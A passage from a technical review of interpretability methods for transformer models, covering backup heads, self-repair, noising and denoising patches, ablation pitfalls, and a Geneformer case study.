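The average response across the eight heads doesn't jump suddenly, even when the last name mover is removed. Randomly chosen heads from a matched set stayed flat. The smooth rise fits a proportional response, but the average could also rise smoothly if each head switched on at a different threshold. The Ahmad experiment is better evidence because it tracks heads individually and varies the dose in smaller steps.

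Ahmad and colleagues found fairly strong evidence for a standing coupling in the settings they tested, but they tested the four larger models on only one task, at the token position where the model gives its true/false answer. The cores in those models were MLP neurons, so only the GPT-2 experiment tests what happens when the disturbed component is an attention head. The results could differ for longer answers or for tasks where many components carry the signal.

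A backup head can have a standing coupling that fits the law exactly and still contribute nothing in the intact model. Suppose a head has an own term of +0.4 and a γ of −0.4. In the intact model, where the dose is +1, it contributes 0.4 − 0.4 = 0. At a dose of 0, it contributes 0.4. The word "counterweight" covers both this head and a suppressor such as L10H7, which works against the answer. Their slopes have the same sign, so a researcher also needs the own term to tell them apart.

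### How much does normalisation explain?

Rushing and Nanda credited rescaling with a substantial part of self-repair, but Ahmad and colleagues found that it explains at most 4.5% of the response they measured. They checked one prominent counterweight in each of three models, on 50 pairs of statements. The 4.5% came from the most extreme dose, and at a dose of −1 rescaling could explain at most 0.6%. In half of the cases they checked, rescaling would have changed the contribution in the wrong direction.

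They also argue that rescaling can't be the main cause, because it multiplies every contribution by a positive number. That could make a counterweight's opposition to the right answer larger or smaller but couldn't turn it into support, and several counterweights did change from opposing the right answer to supporting it.

The two findings conflict less than they seem to, partly because the interventions differ. Deleting a head tends to shorten the residual stream vector, whereas reversing a neuron's signal replaces one normal value with another. At a dose of −1, the rescaling ratio in the three models stayed between 0.99 and 1.08. Ahmad and colleagues accept that rescaling affects experiments that delete components, and that such experiments should control for it.

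The studies also measured different things. Rushing and Nanda asked how much of the lost logit comes back, adding up the effect of rescaling on everything left in the stream. Ahmad and colleagues asked why one later direction changed its contribution. In the earlier example, rescaling multiplied a remaining logit of 11 by 1.02 and restored 0.22. The same rescaling would change a neuron's contribution from −1.0 to −1.02. If the contribution actually goes from −1.0 to +0.5, rescaling accounts for almost none of that change, even though it still adds 0.22 to the total. The 2026 study also used the difference between the logits for "true" and "false", which rescaling tends to affect less than the logit of a single token, as the same example showed.

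Gong and colleagues removed the name movers from GPT-2 small while holding the normalisation factors at their intact values. The documented backups still showed about 80% of the increase in importance they show when the factors can change, so most of their response came from something other than rescaling. Among the remaining heads, the average increase fell below zero. Rescaling had made unrelated heads look a little like backups, and holding the factors constant made the real backups easier to identify.

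## What patching between prompts reveals that removal does not

Ablation removes something from a model that produces the behaviour. Activation patching can also do the reverse, restoring one head's contribution in a run that lacks the behaviour to see whether the behaviour returns. This reverse test can find heads that ablation misses because backups and self-repair compensate for their removal, but it misses others that ablation finds.

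### Noising and denoising

Both directions need two prompts that differ in the fact under study. For the name task, a suitable pair is:

- clean: "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to"
- corrupted: "When Anna and Tom went to the store, Paul gave a drink to"

No name repeats in the corrupted prompt, and nothing in it favours "Mary" over "John". Suppose the logit difference between those two names is 3 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one.

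Noising copies a corrupted activation into the clean run:

1. Run the model on the corrupted prompt and save the head's output.
2. Run the model on the clean prompt, but overwrite the head's output with the saved one. Later components recompute in response.
3. Record how far the logit difference falls below 3.

Denoising copies a clean activation into the corrupted run:

1. Run the model on the clean prompt and save the head's output.
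2. Run the model on the corrupted prompt, but overwrite the head's output with the saved one.
3. Record how far the logit difference rises above 0.

Noising is resample ablation with a matched prompt as the source, so it has the same weaknesses as other kinds of removal. According to Heimersheim and Nanda, noising tests whether an activation is necessary to maintain the behaviour, and denoising tests whether it is sufficient to restore it. Neither method can detect a head that has the same output on both prompts, however much the model relies on it.

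### Substitutes and partners

The two tests differ in the state of the other heads. Noising changes one head while the others process the clean prompt, and denoising changes it while they process the corrupted one. For the OR, AND and additive pairs from the theory section, this gives:

| Effect of patching head A | OR pair | AND pair | Additive pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noising | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Denoising | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |

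Noising gives the same results as removal. Denoising reverses them for OR and AND pairs. Denoising either member of an OR pair restores the behaviour, but denoising only one member of an AND pair has no effect because its partner is still corrupted.

Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate the AND case with an invented circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". A head in the first layer copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer responds to the combination. If the corrupted prompts are random words, noising finds the head, the neuron and the embeddings of both words. Denoising finds only the neuron, because the neuron's clean output already reflects every earlier step. Restoring the head's clean output doesn't recover "Prize" while the word in the position of "Peace" is still random. Denoising therefore tends to find a cross-section of a circuit close to the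 output and to miss the earlier components it depends on.

Denoising can also pick out a component the model could do without. *Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning* (2026) describes a small transformer in which giving the second layer's attention clean information restores full accuracy on a copying task. The model doesn't need that layer's attention for the task, because the first layer has already written the answer into the residual stream. A successful denoising patch shows what a component can do, but a researcher still has to check whether the intact model depends on it.

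### Sorting connections into gates

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, used the difference between the two directions to classify the connections in a circuit. They treat a circuit as a set of edges, each carrying the output of one component to another. Several edges into the same component can form an AND gate, an OR gate or an ADDER gate, which is their name for additive contributions. Noising recovers all the edges of AND and ADDER gates. Denoising recovers all the edges of OR and ADDER gates. Comparing the two circuits then separates the gates:

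| Found by noising | Found by denoising | Classification |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | AND |
| No | Yes | OR |
| Yes | Yes | ADDER |

They checked this on a one-layer toy transformer with two heads, each of which outputs 1. The model adds the two outputs to get x, then computes ReLU(x − 1) for the AND gate or 1 − ReLU(1 − x) for the OR gate, where ReLU replaces negative numbers with 0. On the OR gate, two common search methods found only one of the heads under noising, and a third, which estimates effects from gradients, found neither. All three found both heads under denoising.

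Some confusing results arise because a noising search keeps only one of two redundant heads. ACDC goes through the edges in order and permanently removes any whose removal does little harm. Removing the first edge of an OR gate has no effect, so ACDC leaves it out. That makes the second edge essential, and ACDC keeps it. The resulting circuit contains half of the mechanism, and a different search order would have kept the other half.

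If that is common in real models, repeated searches should find different circuits, and adding denoising should make the circuits more alike. Chen and colleagues found this in GPT-2 small. They ran each search with 30 random seeds and counted the edges on which pairs of circuits differed. For circuits of 1,000 edges on the name task, combining noising and denoising reduced the average difference by about 22 edges with ACDC and about 90 with a method that learns which edges to keep. Removing a combined circuit also did more damage than removing a noising circuit of the same size, as expected if the noising circuit had left out substitutes.

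Chen and colleagues then compared the gates that ACDC found in the name task with the known roles of GPT-2's heads. OR gates almost always collected edges from heads with the same role. For example, several induction heads feed one S-inhibition head, and several S-inhibition heads feed one backup name mover. AND gates mostly joined heads with different roles, such as the duplicate-token and previous-token heads that feed an induction head. They conclude that OR gates typically link backup paths for the same function. This is the best evidence in their paper that the classification reflects real structure in the model, because the search had no access to the roles.

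Their direct test of the gates is weaker evidence. They removed one or two edges into the same component and measured how much the model's predictions changed. Removing one edge of an OR gate had little effect, but this was almost guaranteed because an edge is classified as OR only if noising failed to find it. Removing two edges of an AND gate did about as much damage as removing one. This result is more informative because the classification didn't guarantee it.

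We also can't use the gates to estimate how much of a model is redundant. ACDC found about equal numbers of AND, OR and ADDER edges, while the other two methods found far fewer OR edges in the same model. The labels also depend on cutoffs. If the noising circuit is much larger than the denoising one, many additive edges appear only in the noising circuit and are labelled AND. Chen and colleagues handle this by giving both circuits the same number of edges, which is sensible but somewhat arbitrary. ADDER gates contributed the most to the output, which fits Mueller's suspicion that simultaneous causes usually add.

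Patching in both directions still tests each head in only two situations, with everything else clean and with everything else corrupted. Suppose a behaviour needs any two of three heads. Noising one head has no effect because the other two are enough. Denoising one head also has no effect because one is not enough. Neither test detects any of the three heads, even though nothing else produces the behaviour.

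Aghilar, Fidanza and colleagues (2026), in *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions*, avoid this by measuring a component's contribution in every combination of the others. They record its smallest contribution, its largest, and its contribution alone:

- unique part = smallest
- redundant part = alone − smallest
- synergistic part = largest − alone

A head in an OR pair scores 0, 1 and 0 on these measures, and a head in an AND pair scores 0, 0 and 1. In the two-of-three case, each head also scores 0, 0 and 1, so the method detects the heads, but its label doesn't show that any one of them is dispensable. The method also requires a lot of computation, because the number of combinations doubles with each added component. For GPT-2's name task, Aghilar and colleagues limited the exhaustive version to ten components, or 1,024 combinations.

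### A head's effect depends on its surroundings

Gates treat a head's contribution as present or absent. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues instead measure how much the contribution changes with the rest of the model. Their method needs four runs for each head. Let Y(rest, head) be the logit difference, where the first entry is the prompt for the rest of the model and the second is the prompt that supplies the head's output. Then:

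noising effect = Y(clean, clean) − Y(clean, corrupted)

pure indirect effect = Y(corrupted, clean) − Y(corrupted, corrupted)

interaction = noising effect − pure indirect effect

The pure indirect effect, a term from causal mediation analysis, is what denoising measures. It is the effect that travels through the head alone, with every route around the head held at its corrupted state. Rearranging the last line gives

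noising effect = pure indirect effect + interaction

so every noising experiment measures a sum of two quantities. If they have opposite signs and similar sizes, an important head can have almost no measured effect.

The sign convention is the opposite of the one in the earlier formula for pairs of heads, where substitutes had a positive interaction because removing both did extra damage. Here, a head that the rest of the model can replace has a negative interaction, because its effect is smaller when the rest is clean. This formula gives 0 − 1 = −1 for an OR pair and 1 − 0 = +1 for an AND pair.

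Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues measured all 144 heads of GPT-2 small on 1,000 pairs of prompts like the one above. The ranks below run from the most helpful head to the most harmful.

| Head | Role | Pure effect | Interaction | Noising effect | Rank by pure effect | Rank by noising |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L9H9 | Name mover | +2.575 | −2.281 | +0.294 | 1 | 12 |
| L9H6 | Name mover | +1.085 | −1.558 | −0.473 | 2 | 142 |
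| L10H0 | Name mover | +0.821 | −0.443 | +0.378 | 3 | 10 |
| L5H5 | Induction | +0.020 | +1.062 | +1.082 | 19 | 2 |
| L8H6 | S-inhibition | −0.021 | +1.236 | +1.214 | 133 | 1 |

L9H9, the strongest name mover, moves the logit difference by 2.575 on its own. Noising it changes the difference by only 0.294, about a ninth as much, and eleven other heads rank above it by that measure. Noising L9H6, the second-strongest name mover, improves the model's answer, so a researcher who relied on noising would conclude that L9H6 makes the answer worse.

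Ranking heads by the pure effect fixes this but places most of the heads that detect the repeated name too low. The circuit contains nine duplicate-token, induction and previous-token heads, which detect that "John" has occurred twice. Noising ranks all nine in its top 26, while the pure effect ranks only L5H5 that high, because later heads processing a prompt about Anna and Tom can't use the information that "John" is repeated. L8H6 drops from first place to 133rd for the same reason.

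A large negative interaction could arise even if a head has no backup. L10H7, the copy-suppression head, acts only on words that have already appeared in the text, so on the clean prompt it can oppose L9H9's push towards "Mary". On the corrupted prompt "Mary" never appears, so L9H9's push may go unopposed. This alone would make the pure effect larger than the noising effect. The four runs measure the size of the interaction but don't identify the components responsible for it.

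### When the two directions agree

Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues also derived what makes the interaction large:

interaction = (change in the head) × (curvature) × (change in everything else)

Each change is a vector, the difference between the clean and corrupted activations. The curvature is a matrix of second derivatives, averaged over the states between the four runs, that measures how far the later layers depart from a linear response. If the later layers respond linearly, the curvature is zero and noising and denoising agree exactly. Noising and denoising also nearly agree if the two prompts are very similar, because both changes are small.

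The measurements fit this. In GPT-2 small, the rank correlation between the two effects across all heads is 0.996 for a grammar task where the prompts differ by one word. On the name task, it is 0.919 when the corrupted prompt swaps the two names and 0.509 when it uses three new names. In GPT-2 medium, the correlation with new names is 0.15, so you can infer little about which heads are important in one direction from the list for the other.

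Using very similar prompts doesn't solve this, however. Swapping the names still leaves one repeated, so the heads that detect repetition produce much the same output. Noising then ranks all four induction heads outside the top 26, even L5H5, which ranks second when the corrupted prompt has new names. Noising and denoising agree partly because both miss these heads.

Researchers often check circuit-finding methods on transformers compiled from short programs, because the right circuit is known. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues found essentially no interaction in 99 of 129 such models, for any component and input they tested, so a method that fails on interactions could still do well on most of that benchmark.

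### Why removing everything can do less harm

The effect of noising a group of heads is the sum of the heads' pure effects, their interactions with the rest of the model, and their interactions with each other. Measuring every head separately provides the first two terms but not the third.

The third sum explains why removing all 144 heads of GPT-2 small does less damage than removing only the circuit's 26. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues split the damage between the circuit and the other heads:

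| Heads patched | Fall in the logit difference |
|---|---|
| The 26 circuit heads | 4.75 |
| The other 118 heads | 1.44 |
| Interaction between the groups | −2.52 |
| All 144 heads | 3.68 |

(The first three figures sum to 3.67 because of rounding.)

The interaction is negative because the other heads push the model towards the wrong name once the circuit is patched, and patching them as well removes that push. Patching everything did less harm than patching only the circuit on 860 of the 1,000 pairs, so a few odd prompts don't explain the result.

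If the intact logit difference was close to the 3.56 that Wang and colleagues measured, patching every head gave "Mary" and "John" nearly equal logits, while patching the circuit alone left the logit for "John" about 1.2 higher. That advantage for "John" makes sense if the remaining heads were still processing a prompt in which "John" occurs twice, without the circuit that normally suppresses the repeated name. The fully patched model is therefore a poor baseline for complete loss of the behaviour.

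### Two kinds of backup

A negative interaction term might identify a head as a backup. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues tested this on the eight backup name movers by noising each head twice, once in the intact model and once with the three name movers also patched.

| Backup head | Pure effect | Noising effect, intact model | Change once the name movers are patched |
|---|---|---|---|
| L10H10 | +0.48 | +0.11 | −0.02 |
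| L10H1 | +0.26 | +0.11 | +0.02 |
| L9H0 | +0.08 | −0.02 | +0.01 |
| L10H6 | +0.31 | +0.18 | +0.10 |
| L10H2 | +0.13 | +0.05 | +0.26 |
| L11H9 | +0.03 | +0.05 | +0.07 |
| L9H7 | +0.15 | +0.34 | +0.03 |
| L11H2 | −0.36 | −0.36 | +0.60 |

L10H10, L10H1 and L9H0 have a smaller effect under noising than under denoising, so something in the clean run masks part of their effect. Patching the name movers hardly changes that effect, so the masking comes from something else. The clean run masks little of L10H2's effect, but L10H2 matters much more once the name movers are gone. L11H2's effect changes sign, from lowering the logit difference by 0.36 to raising it by 0.24.

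"Backup" therefore covers both heads that the rest of the model masks in general and heads that respond to the loss of particular other heads. Denoising finds the first kind, such as L10H10, which ranks fourth of 144 by pure effect. It helps little with the second kind, which shows up only when a researcher patches the right group of heads first. The dose experiment by Ahmad and colleagues offers some independent support, as L10H1 showed no measurable response there either.

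The second kind also occurs among MLPs. GPT-2 small can complete "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a plausible later year. Earlier work described the first few MLPs as mostly a chain in which each relies on those before it. Replacing the output of MLP 1 with its average lowers the score by 0.374, and replacing that of MLP 2 lowers it by 0.517. Replacing both lowers it by 1.107, which is 0.216 more than the sum of the two separate drops. By the sign rule, the two MLPs partly substitute for each other.

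### A layer that matters on one prompt

A small 2026 experiment by a data scientist new to the field shows how much patching results can depend on which of the two prompts the researcher starts from. It used Qwen1.5-1.8B-Chat, which has 24 layers of 16 heads. Each prompt lists four fruits, counts off three of them, and leaves the model to name the fourth. The missing fruit is mango in the clean prompt and orange in the corrupted one.

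| | Clean prompt | Corrupted prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Logit of "Mango" minus logit of "Orange", intact model | +9.35 | −10.72 |
| With all 16 heads of layer 12 set to zero | about +8.66 | +0.08 |

On the clean prompt, removing all of the layer's heads leaves 92.6% of the logit difference, so the layer looks dispensable. On the corrupted prompt, the same removal eliminates the model's preference. Denoising, which copies the layer's clean attention output into the corrupted run, moves the logit difference 79.9% of the way to its clean value.

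Removing the heads shrinks the gap between the two prompts' scores from 20.07 to about 8.6, so the model loses more than half of its ability to tell the prompts apart. The midpoint between the scores also shifts by about 5 towards "Mango", which hides most of the loss on the clean prompt, where "Mango" is correct. This explanation also fits the figures and is simpler than the experimenter's, which is that other paths do the same job as the heads on the clean prompt but carry the wrong answer on the corrupted prompt. The experimenter's explanation also has a problem, because the corrupted prompt is an ordinary prompt whose right answer is "Orange", and the intact model gets it right.

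Heads 4 and 9 of the layer also act as partners in this experiment. Denoising either one alone recovers 17.2%, while denoising both recovers 74.8%, more than twice the sum. The experimenter suggests that one head feeds the other, which can't be right because heads in the same layer work in parallel. A later component that needs both inputs, or that responds only above some threshold, would explain the figures. These results come from one pair of prompts in one model, so they don't show how often such layers occur. They do suggest repeating any removal on the corrupted prompt before calling a component dispensable, which takes little extra work.

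### Interactions that single patches cannot detect

Even if a researcher patches every head separately and records every result accurately, the results may not settle how two heads work together. Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026), in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, showed how to work out in advance which interactions a set of patches can miss.

Suppose head A's output feeds head B, and each output can be described by one number, a for A and b for B. Both numbers are 0 in the clean run, and B normally copies A, so b = a. When a researcher patches only A, B recomputes its output and b still equals a. When the researcher patches only B, a stays at 0. Patching one head at a time therefore tests only combinations on the lines b = a and a = 0, however many values the researcher tries.

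Now compare two possible mechanisms for the output:

- first mechanism: a + b
- second mechanism: a + b + a(b − a)

The extra term is zero whenever a = 0 or b = a, which covers every state that single patches can reach.

| Intervention | a | b | First mechanism | Second mechanism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Set A to 1 and let B recompute | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Set B to 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
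| Set A to 1 and hold B at 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Set A to 1 and B to 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |

The mechanisms give the same result for every single patch but differ in the last two rows. More prompts and more precise measurements wouldn't distinguish them, because the experiment never reaches the states where they differ.

The problem grows with the number of heads. If the output is a polynomial of degree 3 or less in a and b, it has 10 coefficients. When heads respond to each other linearly, single patches determine only 7 independent combinations of these coefficients, leaving 3 of 10 dimensions (30.0%) undetermined. With five heads, there are 56 coefficients and single patches determine 16 combinations, leaving 71.4% undetermined. The kind of connection also affects what single patches can miss. Through a linear connection, they can miss even a simple product of two terms, as in the example.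 Through the normalisation step, they can miss only terms of degree 5 or more, and through a softmax, the function that turns attention scores into weights, they cannot miss any polynomial term.

These results are about idealised connections. In trained models, B's response to A scatters around a line, and that scatter carries some information. Kadu and colleagues examined 185 runs in GPT-2 small and two Qwen models with 8 and 9 billion parameters, each covering a pair of attention layers. In all of them, single patches could in principle distinguish every pair of cubic mechanisms. But in 171 runs, the hidden term that the connection predicts was more than ten times as visible, in mean square, when they patched both layers at once. So single patches on real models provide only weak evidence about such interactions, and modest noise could obscure it.

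The remedy is to make the two missing runs. Let Y(u, v) be the output with A set to u and B set to v, and let 0 stand for a head's clean output. The contrast

T = Y(u, v) − Y(u, 0) − Y(0, v) + Y(0, 0)

is zero if B's effect is the same whether or not A has changed. Patching B alone supplies Y(0, v), and the clean run supplies Y(0, 0). The other two need a run with A changed and B held at its clean output, and a run with both set. Apart from its sign, T is the interaction between two removals from the theory section, except that B can't respond when A changes.

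Kadu and colleagues ran this test on GPT-2's name circuit, with S-inhibition heads as A and name movers as B. In the median run, the root mean square of T across the tested states was only 2.62% of the name mover's typical effect, though the largest single value in a run was typically 17.4%. A replication on 24 new prompts, with criteria fixed in advance, also found small values in all eight sentence templates. The planned comparison with heads outside the circuit was inconclusive because most of those heads' contrasts were too close to numerical noise.

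The effects of these heads nearly add here, even though the heads depend strongly on each other elsewhere in the circuit. S-inhibition heads mainly work by changing where the name movers attend, and fixing the name mover's output blocks that route. Only the way later layers combine the two given outputs can still produce an interaction. Single patches would not have shown that it is so small. When Kadu and colleagues fitted a cubic model to the single-patch data and used it to predict T, the typical error was 7.45 logits, compared with 0.010 for guessing zero.

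## When the experiment itself produces the null result

Redundant heads and self-repair can hide a cause even when an ablation works as the researcher intended. Mistakes in the experiment can produce the same null result. The code may remove something other than the head, the metric may have no room to fall, or the replacement value may preserve the information the researcher meant to remove. The same mistakes can make an unimportant head look important, so positive results need checking too.

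### Removing the wrong thing

To remove a head, a researcher has to zero its part of the stacked vector r before the layer multiplies r by the matrix W. In GPT-2 small, r has 768 entries, 64 from each of the 12 heads, and each entry of the layer's output is a weighted sum of all 768:

output(i) = W(i,1) r(1) + W(i,2) r(2) + … + W(i,768) r(768)

Zeroing 64 entries of the output therefore removes a slice of a mixture of all 12 heads.

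Suppose a layer has two heads that supply one number each, r = (3, 5), and W produces their sum and their difference.

| | Sum | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| Intact layer | 8 | −2 |
| Second head zeroed before the multiplication | 3 | 3 |
| Second output zeroed after the multiplication | 8 | 0 |

In the last row, the second head's 5 is still part of the sum, while the first head's 3 has disappeared from the difference.

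Huang found this error in existing code and measured its consequences. On the copying prompts, the effects of removing each of the 144 heads correlated at only 0.057 with the effects the faulty code produced. The two top-five lists had no heads in common, which would happen about 84% of the time with two random lists. The result was similar in DistilGPT2, a smaller relative of GPT-2, with a correlation of 0.001 and no shared heads.

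The error is easy to miss because the faulty code runs normally and changes the model's predictions, so checking that the logits changed would not reveal it. Huang's tests instead check that the chosen head's entries in the input to W are zero, that all other entries are unchanged, and that switching the intervention off restores the original output exactly.

### When the metric has no room to move

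Although GPT-2 small got none of Huang's sums right, the log-probability of the right answer could still fall. The intact model gave it an average log-probability of −7.44, which corresponds to a probability of about 0.06%. Removing one of the top five copying heads lowered the log-probability by 0.27 on average.

Accuracy on the copying task was near its ceiling, at 99.5%. The average log-probability there was −0.83, or a probability of about 44%. Removing one of the top five heads lowered the log-probability by 0.41 on average, which leaves a probability of about 29%. A token with that probability can easily still rank first in a vocabulary of some 50,000. As in the earlier threshold example, accuracy changes only when a wrong answer becomes more probable than the right one. A large enough effect will still lower accuracy that starts near its ceiling, which is impossible when accuracy is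 already at its floor.

### Choosing the controls

If a researcher tests 144 heads and picks the five with the largest effects, some of them may rank that high only by chance, because of the particular prompts used. Huang guards against this by picking heads on one half of the prompts and testing them on the other. The rankings from the two halves had a correlation of 0.974, so chance differences between prompts had little effect on the ranking.

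The top five's average loss of 0.412 nats (units of natural logarithm) was also far above the controls. Huang drew 1,000 random sets of five heads, and 95% of them lost less than 0.113 nats. None reached 0.412, and neither did any of another 1,000 sets drawn from the same layers as the top five.

Huang tested whether the heads matter specifically for copying by subtracting each set's effect on sums from its effect on copying. The difference was 0.139 nats for the top five, and about 8% of random sets had a difference at least as large. Huang then committed to reporting the result of one more run, with 500 prompts per task. The difference shrank to 0.056, and about 27% of random sets matched it. The claim that the heads are specific to copying therefore failed in GPT-2 small, but it held in DistilGPT2, where the difference was 0.492 and no random set matched it.

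Four of the top five heads are in GPT-2's first two layers, where damage can affect everything that follows. None of the five is among the four induction heads in the name circuit, even though induction heads continue repeated sequences. One possible reason is that the induction heads substitute for one another. Huang's experiment can't test this, because Huang removed the heads one at a time and averaged the five results for each set.

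Removing a circuit can also do more damage than removing a random set of components, even if the circuit isn't specific to its task. Li and Subramani compared the accuracy lost when they removed a task's own circuit with the average loss when they removed the circuits of five other tasks. For circuits made of heads and MLP blocks, the difference was only 0.7 percentage points with one circuit-finding method and 5.4 with another. The circuits for different tasks shared many of the same components, mostly MLP blocks. Comparisons with random sets therefore help to show whether a circuit matters at all, but testing whether it matters for one task in particular requires a comparison with another task's circuit.

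A single random set of heads can be a misleading baseline. Kadir and Sonntag (2026), in *What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?*, studied Qwen3-VL-8B, a model that answers questions about images. They forced 100 heads at a time to attend to one part of an image, and measured how much more probable the right answer was when that part contained the right answer than when it contained a wrong one. They tested twelve sets of heads selected for attending to relevant parts of images, and these scored between −0.30 and +0.17. Individual random sets from the same layers scored between −0.34 and +0.84. A researcher who drew only one random set could have found that all twelve selected sets scored higher than random, or that all twelve scored lower.

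Kadir and Sonntag also blocked each set of heads from attending to the image at all. Random sets then had almost no effect, and two of the selected sets scored 17 to 19 standard deviations above the average of 250 random ones. They needed 250 because the smallest possible p-value with R random sets is 1/(R + 1). With 20 sets, that is 0.048, which a standard correction for testing twelve selected sets would raise to 0.57. With 250 sets, it is 0.004, or 0.048 after the correction.

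### Zero, mean and optimal ablation

*Thinking Sparks!* (2025) explains that mean ablation removes the variation in a head's output, while zero ablation also removes the average. During training, later components adapt to the head's usual output, which may be far from zero. Zeroing the head can therefore give them inputs that never occurred in training, and the damage may have little to do with the information the head carried.

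A hobbyist's experiment from May 2026 shows how much this choice can matter. It used Gemma 2 2B and a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites the residual stream as a combination of a few patterns called features. One feature activated when a word appeared for the second time. To find the head responsible, the hobbyist ablated the heads of layer 12 one at a time and measured how much the feature's activation changed.

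| Head | Zero ablation | Mean ablation |
|---|---|---|
| L12H3 | −57% | +7% |
| L12H0 | −19% | +4% |
| L12H6 | −12% | +1% |
| L12H2 | about 0% | +14% |

L12H3 seems to drive the feature under zero ablation, but none of these heads seems to under mean ablation. The experimenter had half-written a report of a one-head circuit before trying mean ablation, then concluded there was no principled reason to prefer the zero-ablation result.

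But the mean-ablation result may be the misleading one. Suppose a feature's activation is the amount by which its input exceeds 8. L12H3 adds 5 to the input and everything else adds 5, so the activation is 2. Setting the head to zero reduces the input to 5 and switches the feature off. Setting the head to its average of 5 leaves the activation at 2.

Which result is right depends on why the head outputs 5. If it outputs 5 on all text, it provides a constant offset and no information about repetition. If it outputs 5 only when a word has been repeated, it does the job the experimenter was looking for. Every test prompt contained a repeated word, and the averages came from those same prompts, so mean ablation would have preserved a repetition signal. Taking the average from prompts without repetition, as Wang and colleagues did for the name task, would distinguish the two explanations.

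Zero and mean ablation sometimes agree. In the same experiment, removing L12H6 lowered a different feature by about 30% with either method. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that removing the five heads in Llama-3.1-8B most important for GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, lowered performance by 40.6% with zero ablation and 36.3% with mean ablation. Zeroing five random heads lowered it by about 6%. An unnatural replacement value is therefore unlikely to explain most of the damage in that case.

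Li and Janson address the problem by separating two ways in which a replacement value can do harm. Deletion is the loss of the information that the head's output carried about the prompt. Spoofing is the harm from the replacement value itself, which may make the model treat the prompt as a different one or put later components in an unfamiliar state. To measure deletion with as little spoofing as possible, Li and Janson replace the output with the constant that does the least damage:

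a* = the value of a that minimises E[L(M(X, a), M(X))]

Here M(X) is the intact model's prediction on prompt X, M(X, a) is its prediction with the head's output set to a, and L measures the difference between them. There is no formula for a*, so Li and Janson start from the head's average output and improve it by gradient descent. They call the method optimal ablation.

No other uninformative replacement does less expected damage than a*, the constant with the lowest expected damage. Zero, mean and resample ablation all use a value that doesn't depend on the current prompt, so their expected damage is either the damage from one constant or an average over several, and an average can't be lower than its smallest member. Since a* also deletes all the head's information about the prompt, any extra damage from another method must come from spoofing.

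Li and Janson measured this for the heads and MLPs of GPT-2 small on the name task. For the median component, optimal ablation did 11.1% as much damage as zero ablation, 17.7% as much as resample ablation and 33.0% as much as mean ablation. For a typical component, most of the damage under the three common methods therefore came from the replacement value rather than the missing information.

Optimal ablation mainly protects against false positives. It can't reveal a redundant head, because backups can still compensate when the head's output is constant. Like mean ablation, it will also miss a head that outputs the same useful signal on every prompt in the task, because the best constant will include that signal.

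### Geneformer: distributed, or only somewhere else?

Geneformer is a transformer trained on gene activity in single cells, with genes in place of words. *Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability Reveals Attention Captures Co-Expression* (Kendiukhov, 2026) tested whether Geneformer's attention heads encode which genes regulate which others. The version tested has 18 layers with 18 heads each, 324 in total.

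The test treats the attention between two genes as a prediction of whether silencing one will change the activity of the other. Kendiukhov compared these predictions with laboratory experiments that silenced 280 genes, one at a time. The metric, AUROC, is the probability that a gene whose activity changed gets a higher score than one whose activity didn't. Guessing gives 0.5, and the intact model scored 0.704.

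Kendiukhov ranked the heads by how well their attention matched a database of known regulatory relationships, then zeroed them in groups.

| Heads removed | Drop in AUROC | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 5 top-ranked | −0.0002 | 0.24 |
| 10 top-ranked | 0.0000 | 0.94 |
| 20 top-ranked | 0.0003 | 0.60 |
| 50 top-ranked | 0.0021 | 0.10 |
| 10 random | 0.0029 | 0.009 |
| 20 random | 0.0071 | below 0.00000001 |
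| 50 random | 0.0002 | 0.35 |
| All 18 in layer 14 | 0.0000 | none given |

Kendiukhov concluded that the "regulatory" heads matter less than random heads and that the model's ability to predict these changes is redundant and distributed across the network. The comparison with random heads is weak because it relies mainly on one random draw of 20 heads. With 50 heads, ablating random heads instead does less damage than ablating the top-ranked ones.

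Two other kinds of intervention also had little or no effect. When Kendiukhov made the top-ranked heads attend equally to every gene, which destroys their attention patterns without silencing them, the score changed by at most 0.0004. Kendiukhov also found that zeroing the MLP in layer 15, or the MLPs in layers 13 to 15 together, didn't change the score at all.

Kendiukhov argues that agreement between three kinds of intervention makes it unlikely that any small group of heads holds the regulatory signal. But some of the results are suspiciously exact, because removing a whole layer of heads would normally change a score at least slightly, even if the heads were irrelevant to the task. The score probably comes from the attention in layer 13, the study's main layer, which also scores 0.704 in the intact model. If so, the heads in layer 14 and the MLPs in layers 13 to 15 all act too late to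 affect it. Zeroing the MLP in layer 8, which acts earlier, did lower the score, by 0.005.

The depth of the heads could also explain why ablating random heads did more damage. Attention in the late layers matches the regulatory database best, so the top-ranked heads are probably concentrated there, where many can't affect layer 13. Random heads come from the whole model, so more of them act before that layer. Ablating random heads from the same layers as the top-ranked ones would have tested this.

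Kendiukhov did check that the interventions changed the model. *Mechanistic interpretability of biological foundation models*, Kendiukhov's own account of the work, explains that a null result means little if the head's output was already close to zero. Intervening on top-ranked heads changed the logits 23 times as much as intervening on random ones. But the logits come at the end of the model, so they would change even if an intervention came too late to affect the score. A useful check has to show that the intervention can affect whatever the researcher measures.

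At best, the three interventions support the claim that the signal is "not in these heads". To show that it is distributed, Kendiukhov would have needed to find a larger group of heads whose removal destroys it. The intact model scores 0.204 above guessing, and the most damaging removal lowered its score by 0.0071.

The model may also contain little regulatory knowledge. A gene's variability from cell to cell predicts, with an AUROC of 0.881, whether its activity will change, which is much better than attention does. Adding attention scores to simple measures like this one lowered the AUROC by 0.0004. Kendiukhov acknowledges that the evidence can't settle whether the model never learned the regulatory relationships or stores them in a form that these methods can't extract.

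### Making a null result informative

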